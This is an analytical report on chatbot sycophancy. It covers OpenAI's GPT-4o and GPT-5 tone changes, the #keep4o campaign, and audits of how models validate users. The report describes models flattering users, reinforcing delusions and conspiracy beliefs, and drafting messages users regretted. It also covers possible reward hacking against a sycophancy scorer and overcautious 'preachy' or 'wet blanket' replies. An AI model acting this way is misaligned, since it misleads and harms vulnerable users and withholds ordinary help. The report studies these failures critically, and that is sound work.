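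Meta still let user approval influence the chatbot's development. It used the predicted clicks and continuations to help choose replies for later training data, a weaker influence than rewarding the chatbot for them directly, and it continued to judge each version by engagement. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Some of that rise may have been a real improvement, since the replies also became less preachy, but engagement figures cannot distinguish improvement from flattery.

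### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

Anthropic has compared users' ratings with signs of harm in conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to adopt Claude's moral judgements, or lead the user to let Claude make decisions that depend on the user's own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or does next.

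Severe potential to distort users' beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The most common mechanism in moderate and severe cases was sycophantic validation, such as confirming a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%).

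The team then examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. A reward signal based on these ratings would therefore tend to favour some of the conversations that most need correcting. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

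The link between harm and approval may be partly indirect. People who submit ratings are not typical users, and personal conversations may earn more thumbs-up whatever the chatbot writes. Disempowerment potential is also broader than sycophancy, since it includes writing a whole message for someone who asked for one. But the result is in the same direction as those of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and it comes from people using a real product for their own purposes.

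The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe signs of disempowerment also rose over the period, particularly after May 2025, the month after OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. Sharma, McCain and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was new Claude models, changes in how much people trusted AI, or a different mix of people submitting ratings. The rise therefore does not show that Claude became more sycophantic, but there is also no sign in these data that the backlash against OpenAI reduced the problem at a competitor.

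Some users regretted following Claude's advice. In about 50 cases, people had sent messages to others, often partners, former partners or relatives, that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a similar number of cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts that Claude had validated. Some had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, but most still expressed belief rather than regret, and some thanked Claude.

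One likely reason for the difference is that other people respond to a message. An angry reply from a partner can show the sender within minutes that the advice was bad, whereas a person who believes in a conspiracy can treat an angry reply as further evidence of it. The groups are small, and the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they would have missed people who changed their minds a week later.

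Ratings miss later regret for the same reason. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a draft may regret sending it an hour later but never return to change the rating. A developer could capture some of this regret by asking users to rate important advice again after a week.

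## Later cases in which users asked for the warmer model back

A developer that makes its chatbot less sycophantic should expect complaints if many users like being validated. OpenAI received such complaints in August 2025, less than four months after users had complained that ChatGPT flattered them too much. Over the following seven months, the company changed ChatGPT's tone several times, not always in the same direction.

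### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Complaints filled r/ChatGPT almost at once, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. A user whose post received 10,000 upvotes wrote "I'm done" and said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a student who told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and another user who thought it might be time to get used to Google's Gemini.

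Users complained about more than coldness. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) lists shorter answers, slower replies and tighter usage limits, even for subscribers. Other users had lost a working routine, or suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to cheaper models.

OpenAI quickly gave in and restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers, though GPT-5 remained the default. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the reversal came within 24 hours, while Platformer dates Altman's announcement to Sunday 10 August. Altman also raised the limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode and wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work "was a mistake".

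The reversal therefore took between one and three days, compared with five in April. OpenAI knew the cause almost immediately because it had removed the model itself, and it only had to make an existing model available again. Public backlash works quickly when a change is sudden and visible, and it did so here even though the change had made ChatGPT less sycophantic. Subscribers probably got back the version that OpenAI had restored in April, which Altman had apparently also considered too flattering.

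OpenAI then changed GPT-5 itself, announcing on 15 August, eight days after the launch, that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. In the post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company said users would notice "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" or "Great start". It added that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality".

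That claim is hard to assess because the announcement gave no scores and did not explain what the tests measured. "Good question" is flattery if the model also says it in response to bad questions. A test of whether the model agrees with false statements would not detect this, since a model can praise users more without agreeing with them more.

OpenAI later tested for problems that its August tests could have missed. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the 15 August version scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on mental health, where higher is better. A version from 3 October scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI did not have these two tests when it released the August version. They measure how the model handles dependence and distress, which overlap with sycophancy but are not the same thing. The low August scores show that a statement about sycophancy alone was weak evidence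 that the warmer model was safe. Because OpenAI compared only these two versions, we cannot tell from the scores whether the added warmth did any harm.

Some people disliked the warmer version straight away. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a software developer about to launch a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in replies. Altman seemed to expect such disagreement. In a post included in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI to rollout a friendlier ChatGPT-5 personality with subtle phrases* (2025), he called the update an improvement for most users but said the "real solution" was to let people customise ChatGPT's style much more.

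### "Code Orange" and "code red"

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that was safer for people in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by the middle of the month, Altman was saying the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and was ready to accommodate users who missed the old warmth. Customers could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

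The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told the reporters that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

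The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April had brought people back more often, so staff who needed to raise daily users by another 5% would have had a reason to favour similar versions unless another test ruled those versions out. They might also have met the target without sycophancy, through faster replies or better search.

OpenAI had used the same level of alert for the opposite purpose a few months earlier. It declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring and devoted more resources to the problem, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025).

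On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red", the company's highest level of urgency, above yellow and orange (Jacobs, 2025, *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT as rival AI models catch up*). OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT. Google had reported that Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in October.

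According to the *Journal*, Altman's memo told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave the example that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". These signals include one-click ratings and users' choices between pairs of answers. The *Journal* links the signals to both GPT-4o's sycophancy and a rise in daily users that one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". Some employees had warned that relying on them too heavily could make the model unsafe.

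Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters on LM Arena, the public ranking formerly called Chatbot Arena, tend to favour the more agreeable answer, especially on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Training a model to win these votes therefore risks making it more sycophantic, particularly about personal conflicts.

Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, concluded that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if that made its models more sycophantic. The published lines of the memo do not go that far. According to the *Journal*, Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of user signals and could now keep their benefits. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep these signals from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced them with expert review and extensive testing. How much weight the signals received in later models is unknown.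 The memo does establish that Altman wanted staff to get more out of them about seven months after OpenAI had blamed feedback signals for contributing to the April failure.

Complaints about GPT-5's coldness were at most part of the reason. The *Journal* describes OpenAI as worried about losing users to Google and about paying for its computing contracts. Either worry could lead a company to weaken a correction for sycophancy, even without a public campaign against the correction.

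### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back in August because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

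The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers, who had to select it themselves. If one user in 20 had a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. The Decoder estimated that 0.1% could represent hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one that called for "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o".

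The August concession had lasted about six months, although Altman had promised in October to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults. Even before it ended, some subscribers could lose GPT-4o in the conversations for which they valued it. Wu notes that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

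On 17 February, OpenAI withdrew the label that gave software developers the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. Developers could still use GPT-4o, but the newest fixed version on offer in August 2026 dated from November 2024, so users could not fully recreate the model they had known in 2025. GPT-5.1, one of the two replacements that OpenAI said it had shaped in response to these users, also left ChatGPT, on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

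### What the keep4o users wanted

Wu conducted the largest study of the campaign to save GPT-4o. It covers 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined a set of themes, reasons and demands, tested the definitions on samples, and had GPT-4o mini apply them to the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify.

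About 40% of the classified posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count towards two kinds of reason. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an adequate replacement.

Users demanded more than the model's return. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 42% they asked for continued access. In about a fifth, they objected to changes in how models behaved, including the automatic switching, and in another fifth they wanted more control over which model they used. Only 2% of all the classified posts were mainly about alternatives such as moving to another service.

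For Lai's study of the first days of the campaign, two researchers read 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. They found emotional attachment in 27% of the posts and dependence on GPT-4o for work in 13%, with 6% expressing both. One user had relied on the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a "huge blow". Another, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A third wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression.

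Their attachment to GPT-4o, which no competitor sold, helps explain why these users campaigned instead of leaving. Lai also found that language about rights was most common where people felt coerced. It appeared in about half (16 of 31) of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with about 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Lai treats this difference as suggestive because the first group was so small.

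These users had stronger grounds for complaint than a wish for compliments. They had spent months learning how to work with one model, they were paying for it, and OpenAI removed it without warning. Some also described benefits much greater than convenience. Schechner (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, writes that Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, cried when he learned of the retirement. Estrella credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt. Nobody can know what would have happened without it, but that is also true of many cases in which people blame the chatbot for harm.

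Users also objected to stigma, in about 13% of the posts with a demand. They opposed being described as addicted or delusional, and claims that their accounts were fake. Wu lists some of the provocations. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as roon, wrote of the model, "I hope it dies soon", and later deleted the post.

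Researchers have sometimes discounted the users' reasons too. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes the users' claim that newer models had lost empathy. It suggests seeing the campaign as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss", and cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal.

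That warning is serious, because a sycophantic model would produce grateful users whether or not it had helped them. But it doesn't justify ignoring what they say. If all praise for a model counts as a symptom, no evidence from its users could show that it did them good. Grieving users may also have a sound complaint about short notice or a broken working routine. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people again after several months without GPT-4o, and comparing their health and relationships with those of similar users who never became attached.

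Users could want GPT-4o back without wanting sycophancy. A novelist may want its style, for example, and a lonely person its patience. But OpenAI could not give them those traits without the false agreement, because GPT-4o combined them all.

Neither study shows how common these views were. People who campaign under a hashtag are a self-selected group, and the average account in Wu's collection posted almost ten times. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. Both studies record the reasons people gave in public, which may differ from their motives. Wu's percentages are provisional because so far only one human researcher has checked the language model's coding of reasons, and the coding of themes and demands has not yet had the same checks. The researcher's check covered a sample of 200 posts and found moderate to good agreement.

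### Similar losses at other companies

OpenAI's staff had seen a reaction like this before. In 2020 the company supplied the language model for Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. In 2023 Replika removed erotic role play. Lai cites a case study by Ciriello and colleagues in which users experienced that change as the death of their companion and accused Replika's maker of betraying them.

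Another companion app, Soulmate, shut down. Some of its users tried to recreate their companions on another service, and others mourned them as they would a person. They had little reason to campaign, since no company remained to restore the app, whereas ChatGPT's users could appeal to OpenAI, which still had the old model.

People can also become attached to models that are not known for flattery. On 2 August 2025, five days before the launch of GPT-5, about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, a model family that Anthropic had just switched off after about two months' notice. According to Platformer, they mourned its voice and its influence on their lives. None of these cases shows users resisting a correction of sycophancy, because the companies were changing or ending something else. They suggest that removing any well-loved model, even an honest one, would have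 caused part of the anger seen in August 2025.

### GPT-5.3 Instant and the "preachy" tone

By early 2026, users had a different complaint about ChatGPT's manner. On 3 March, OpenAI updated its most-used model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could be overly cautious or "preachy", and that its tone could feel "cringe" because it made unwarranted assumptions about people's intentions or emotions. The correction came less than three months after GPT-5.2's release in December, and OpenAI had already adjusted the model's style once, in February.

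Two of OpenAI's examples show that these complaints do not fit on a scale from cold to warm. GPT-5.2 Instant was too guarded when asked to help with the trajectory of a long-distance arrow, beginning with a long explanation of what it would not do. It was too sympathetic when asked why the user could not find love in San Francisco, beginning, "First of all — you're not broken".

OpenAI described that reassurance as unnecessary and unhelpful, and said GPT-5.3 Instant went straight to the answer. But the new reply also told the user "You might not be the problem", credited them with wanting authenticity and depth, and said dating in the city is harder for "high-quality people". The old reply had at least suggested that the user might be choosing unavailable partners or looking in too narrow a circle. On this question, the model OpenAI presented as the improvement dropped the irritating phrase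 but arguably validated the user more.

A single example cannot show how the two models differ in general, and GPT-5.3 Instant may have drawn on earlier conversations, since it mentions that the user is about to move to New York. The example is still a good illustration of the theory's prediction that a company responding to complaints will remove the wording people notice and leave subtler validation in place.

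Some users left before the correction. The reviewer who wrote Digital Trends' *OpenAI releases ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and says it's less cringe* had switched to Claude because of ChatGPT's overbearing replies. Most keep4o users stayed and protested. If that difference is common, a company that listens to its remaining users will hear less and less from those who wanted a plainer chatbot.

### Overshoot or different users?

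The overshoot model does not describe GPT-5 well, even though ChatGPT was too warm in April and too cold in August, and OpenAI then made it warmer again. In that model, such swings occur because a developer keeps responding to a fault it has already corrected. But the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI replaced in August was probably still too sycophantic, so the company was correcting a current fault. The pressure for growth in October and December came largely from competitors, which the overshoot model leaves out.

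The complaints probably reversed between April and August because they came largely from different groups of users. In April, people shared screenshots of absurd praise from ChatGPT, much of which they had provoked for fun. In August, the most distressed users were those who had built their work or a relationship around GPT-4o. When OpenAI made ChatGPT somewhat warmer to satisfy them, other users immediately objected. But no study has followed the same people through these changes, so some may have found ChatGPT too flattering in April and too cold in August.

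Differences in users' preferences can look like overshoot. Suppose 70 users prefer a warmth of 40 on a scale of 100, and 30 prefer 80. Each user complains in proportion to how far the model's warmth is from their preference. With the model at 80, the 70 users complain that it is too warm, and the total is 70 × 40 = 2,800. If the developer reduces warmth to 40, the other 30 complain that it is too cold, but the total falls to 30 × 40 = 1,200, the lowest that any single level can produce. A developer that took the new complaints as proof of overshoot would restore some of the warmth and displease more people.

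If the 30 users who want warmth post ten times as often as the others, complaints at a level of 40 rise to 12,000, while complaints at 80 stay at 2,800. A developer that counts posts would then choose 80, the level that suits the smaller group.

Personality settings are a sensible way to handle this conflict where it concerns tone, and they would also have addressed the keep4o users' objection to losing their choice. They are a poor remedy for false agreement, because someone who selects "friendly" has not asked to be told that a bad plan is good. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone alone did not make replies significantly more persuasive, so a developer could try to offer warmth without undue validation. It would have to test each setting for sycophancy separately.

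The table compares the episodes. "More" and "less" refer to warmth or validation.

| Episode | Direction of the pressure | Delay | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | Less | About 5 days | The update did not return, but the version before it stayed the default until August. |
| August 2025: OpenAI restores GPT-4o for subscribers | More | 1 to 3 days | About 6 months |
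| August 2025: OpenAI makes GPT-5 warmer | More | 8 days | OpenAI later added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. |
| October and December 2025: "Code Orange" and "code red" | Probably more, through growth targets and user signals | No single fault to count from | Effect on later models unknown |
| February 2026: OpenAI retires GPT-4o | More from keep4o users, whom OpenAI overrode | 6 months after the model's return | GPT-4o remained out of ChatGPT. |
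| March 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant | Less preaching and less unwanted reassurance | Under 3 months | Unknown |

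## Audits of models before and after the backlash

When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it assured users that the model had not become more sycophantic. To check this claim, an auditor has to send the same messages to an older and a newer model and score both sets of replies by the same rules. One such comparison measures how large a correction was, and repeating it on later releases shows whether the correction lasts.

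### The first days after the rollback

Early checks were informal. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It offered to explore the idea "in a philosophical or metaphorical sense", then said no evidence supported the literal claim. Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, answered, "Nah, you're not a god". A single reply from each chatbot is weak evidence, especially since a claim to be a god is among the easiest to reject.

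*Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) presented a more systematic test on 30 April, the day after OpenAI finished the rollback. "Glazing" is slang for excessive flattery. Thacker was responding to reports that ChatGPT had told people they were prophets and had exaggerated their IQs. The test checks whether a model validates obviously irrational beliefs and goes along with conspiratorial thinking. Thacker's worst case was a model that tells a potential mass shooter that their cause is just. The test can catch dangerous failures, but a model could pass it and still endorse a seriously flawed business plan, because the plan is not obviously irrational.

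Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* on 8 May 2025. He agreed that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy before the April release, but wondered what such tests would have shown. A score helps only if the company has decided in advance what score is too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the March version of GPT-4o had scored 0.15 for sycophancy and the April update 0.19. Without such a limit, staff who wanted to launch could have called the rise small, especially since the A/B results were good.

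### GPT-5 against the restored GPT-4o

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores in August 2025, in the system card for GPT-5. It tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic but were chosen as likely to draw out a bad reply, so the scores don't measure how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (64% lower than GPT-4o), and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040 (72% lower).

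The second measurement was closer to ordinary use. OpenAI estimated how many replies were sycophantic in a random sample from early A/B tests with real users. The share was 69% lower with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% lower among paying users. OpenAI gave only these relative figures. If one GPT-4o reply in ten had been sycophantic, the rate with GPT-5 would have been about one in 32 for free users and one in 40 for paying users. If GPT-4o's rate had been one in 100, the same percentage reductions would have meant a much smaller change in what people saw.

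The GPT-4o in these tests was the latest version, which ChatGPT had used since OpenAI withdrew the April update. By OpenAI's own measure, that model was still nearly three times as sycophantic as its successor. The reduction OpenAI measured came three months after the rollback, when the company trained a new model partly to be less sycophantic.

These figures may overstate the improvement. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5, so the model may have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that the scorer detects. If the scorer penalises "What a brilliant idea!" but does not detect a missing warning, training will remove such compliments without fixing the missing warnings, and a test that uses the same scorer will show a large improvement. OpenAI did not explain how its score defines sycophancy or whether it used a different scorer for the tests. The A/B result has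 the same weakness if OpenAI used that scorer there too.

The figures also soon went out of date. They describe GPT-5 at launch, a version most people used for about a week, and OpenAI published no new score for the warmer version that followed.

### ChatGPT in the app and through the programming interface

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, compared the same two models. Most researchers test models through an API, a programming interface for software developers, because they can automate it cheaply. Ordinary users talk to ChatGPT in its app or on its website, where OpenAI may add its own standing instructions and filters. OpenAI offers API versions meant to reproduce the models in the app, and the team mainly wanted to know whether they behave the same way.

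The researchers adapted SpiralBench, a test created by Sam Paech, who also worked on the new study. They wrote fourteen opening messages, some about conspiracies or pseudoscientific theories and others in the voice of people showing signs of mania or psychosis. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, with instructions to behave like someone searching for meaning. From each opening, it held 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using each model both in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. For the app conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand. GPT-4o was still available there because OpenAI had restored it for subscribers.

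Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply for four harmful behaviours and four helpful ones. The harmful ones were overt praise or sycophancy, treating a delusion as true, raising the emotional stakes, and giving dangerous advice. The helpful ones were disagreeing with the user, calming the conversation, steering it to safer ground, and suggesting outside help. Graders marked the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the team calculated:

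mean intensity = sum of all strengths ÷ number of turns

Mean intensity combines how often a model misbehaves with how strongly it does so. For example, a model that flatters mildly (strength 1) in eight of 20 turns and strongly reinforces a delusion (strength 3) in four others has a total of 8 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 20, or a mean of 1 per turn. Mean intensity could fall to a third because the model misbehaves in a third as many turns, or because it misbehaves as often but at strength 1 instead of 3.

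In the app, GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was three times as intense as GPT-5's. This result, obtained with human graders and a different method from OpenAI's, supports the company's claim of a real improvement. But the ratio combines all four harmful behaviours, so it doesn't show that flattery itself fell to a third of its earlier level. It is also based on only 14 conversations per model in each setting, all with the same simulated personality.

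GPT-5 improved much less on the helpful behaviours, which rose only slightly in the app. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that it remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back. If a user claimed that the government controls the weather, GPT-5 would be less likely to tell them they had uncovered a great secret, but it might still not tell them they were wrong. This is roughly what the theory of reputation predicted, since users notice exaggerated praise more easily than a missing objection. The prediction was only partly right, though, because GPT-5 also reinforced delusions less, even though people who hold a delusion are badly placed to complain when a model reinforces it.

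The API overstated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app, while GPT-5's was somewhat less intense. Testing only through the API would therefore have shown a gap of roughly sixfold or more between the two models, instead of the threefold gap in the app. GPT-4o also suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. If the underlying model was the same in both, as the team assumed from OpenAI's documentation, something in the app was changing its behaviour substantially.

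Averages over a whole conversation can mislead too. GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often in the app, but at different times. GPT-4o suggested it often from the start, and most often at the fourth turn. A person whose beliefs become more extreme over an hour may need that suggestion more at the end than at the beginning. A test that stopped after a few turns would have made GPT-4o look more helpful than it was later on.

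The two research assistants often disagreed about where they saw sycophancy, even though they had a written definition and read every line. Their scores correlated at 0.41 for individual behaviours and at 0.52 for harmful and helpful behaviour combined, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. This disagreement helps explain why ordinary users' complaints are an uneven guide to sycophancy. GPT-5's grades agreed with each assistant's more closely than the assistants agreed with each other. The main findings were the same whichever grader the team used, so they don't depend on GPT-5 grading its own replies too favourably.

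The study's most troubling result for anyone trying to measure persistence was that the same API endpoint's behaviour had completely reversed when the team retested it two months later. An endpoint is the address and model name to which developers send their requests, and a company can change the model behind it without changing the name. An audit therefore describes a model on a particular date. A developer could pass an audit in March and release a more flattering version under the same name in May, or fix a fault that researchers keep citing for a year.

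### Simulated crises across 77 model versions

Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, published a much larger audit on 31 August 2026. It tested 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. The team created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult. It generated more than 50,000 conversations of around 20 messages each, enough for about four between each model variant and each simulated user.

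Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, while the rest, such as helping someone write a story about suicide, are less clear-cut. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic. Transluce published the transcripts so that other researchers can check the scores.

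The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. The rate was 69 to 82% for a group of older models that included GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's competitors therefore had much the same problem, although the complaints of April 2025 were about ChatGPT. The improvement has been uneven. If real conversations went like the simulated ones, the worst of the newest models would be about 18 times as likely as the best to reinforce a person's delusions.

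Transluce warns that it could test the older models only through the API, because their developers had removed them from the consumer apps. This matters because Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. If its rate in the app had been half as high as in Transluce's tests, it would have been around 35 to 41%, close to the rate for the worst of the newest models. This estimate is rough, because halving the intensity of the behaviour need not halve the share of conversations in which it appears. Even from that lower rate, the fall to 2% for the best models would be very large.

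Among the models it could test in both the consumer app and the API, Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from banners that show users where to find help. This agrees with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. The large gap between the app and the API for GPT-4o may have been unusual, in which case the API figures for other older models could be fairly accurate.

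Transluce may have tested a version of GPT-4o that predates the 2025 updates people complained about. If it ran the tests after OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's version from the API in February 2026, the model dated from November 2024 or earlier. The high rate at which it reinforced delusions would then show that GPT-4o had this problem months before the public noticed, at least without whatever protection the app provided.

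### Everyday decisions across 54 models

Conlon and Schwardmann's survey covered ordinary decisions rather than crises. Alongside their experiment, they sent 60 standard opening messages, a pair for each of the 30 decisions, to 54 other models from eight companies. In the decision about sharing money with a stranger, for example, one message leaned towards sending little or nothing and the other towards sending a substantial amount.

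Pairing the messages makes it possible to detect sycophancy when there is no correct answer. A model with a consistent view of generosity would encourage one of these users and question the other, so a model that encourages both is following the user. On average, the surveyed models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and much less sycophantic than the version with an extra instruction to build confidence.

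Newer models in the survey showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy, which is reassuring for anyone who fears that competition makes models more flattering. The finding is also consistent with a modest fall in sycophancy. A dramatic fall is less likely, because Conlon and Schwardmann list several reasons not to worry about market pressure, and a steep decline across the industry would have been the strongest. Everyday agreement therefore probably did not fall as sharply as the reinforcement of delusions did in Transluce's tests.

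The survey covers only a model's first reply, whereas the most harmful conversations of 2025 lasted for days or weeks. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the first reply was a good predictor of the rest of a three-minute conversation. On tasks where that reply was more supportive, the chatbot did less to move participants away from their initial leanings. Longer conversations could go differently. The survey's 30 decisions also provide little evidence about the personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied.

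### How crisis replies can improve without everyday agreement

Developers can train a model to behave differently when it detects signs of danger. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress, respond with care and direct people to support, and that replies falling short of its desired behaviour had dropped by 65 to 80%. Training a model to be careful when someone mentions hearing voices does not teach it to be careful when someone mentions a plan to open a café. ChatGPT also automatically switches sensitive conversations to another model, which leaves replies in all other conversations unchanged.

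Crisis replies are also easier to grade. Clinicians can broadly agree that a chatbot should not tell someone with psychosis that the radio is sending them messages, and a developer can turn that agreement into a rubric and then a reward signal. No comparable group of experts can settle whether a particular person should leave a job or lend money to a brother. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in their study of raters that agreeing with the user is reasonable in most everyday conversations. Penalizing all agreement would therefore make the model worse. The reward signal has to distinguish sound plans from weak ones, often with little information about the person proposing them.

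Because crises are rare, even a complete correction there would barely change the overall rate of sycophancy. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a delusion, and that the model validates the user wrongly in 75% of those conversations and 30% of all others. The overall rate is:

0.001 × 75% + 0.999 × 30% = 30.05%

If training cuts the rate in delusional conversations from 75% to 15%, the overall rate falls only to 29.99%. These numbers are invented, but with similar proportions, a survey of everyday decisions could show no change in the same year that a crisis audit showed a large improvement, and both would be right. The improvement in crises would still matter a great deal, because the harm per conversation is much greater.

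This does not fully reconcile the audits, because OpenAI's A/B figures cover ordinary traffic, and a fall of 69 to 75% in a random sample of replies cannot come mainly from rare crises. OpenAI's score may have mostly measured praise and flattering language, which GPT-5 did reduce, while Conlon and Schwardmann also counted the arguments on each side. A chatbot can drop every compliment and still give three reasons for a plan and one against it. Alternatively, GPT-5 may have improved sharply while other companies' models did not, so the average moved little. If a fifth of the newer models had become 70% less sycophantic and the rest had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by only 14%, which could be hard to see among models that differ widely. OpenAI may also have reversed some of the improvement when it made later versions warmer.

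Researchers could test the first explanation by asking GPT-4o and its successors about the same everyday decisions, then scoring praise separately from how one-sided the arguments are. If only praise fell, OpenAI's correction changed less than its percentages suggest. If both fell, the lack of a trend in the survey is probably due to the other companies' models.

### What developers report about their 2026 models

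In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more of what it calls "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic found this small sign of overcorrection through measurement rather than complaints, and would have missed it if it had measured only sycophancy.

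OpenAI's system cards have come to give sycophancy less prominence. The introduction to GPT-5's card listed minimising sycophancy as one of three significant advances, alongside fewer invented facts and better obedience to instructions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, opens with seven points about cyberattacks, attempts to bypass safeguards, unauthorised actions by the model and similar dangers, and sycophancy is not among them. The change of emphasis is understandable for a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws, and it doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra flatters people more.

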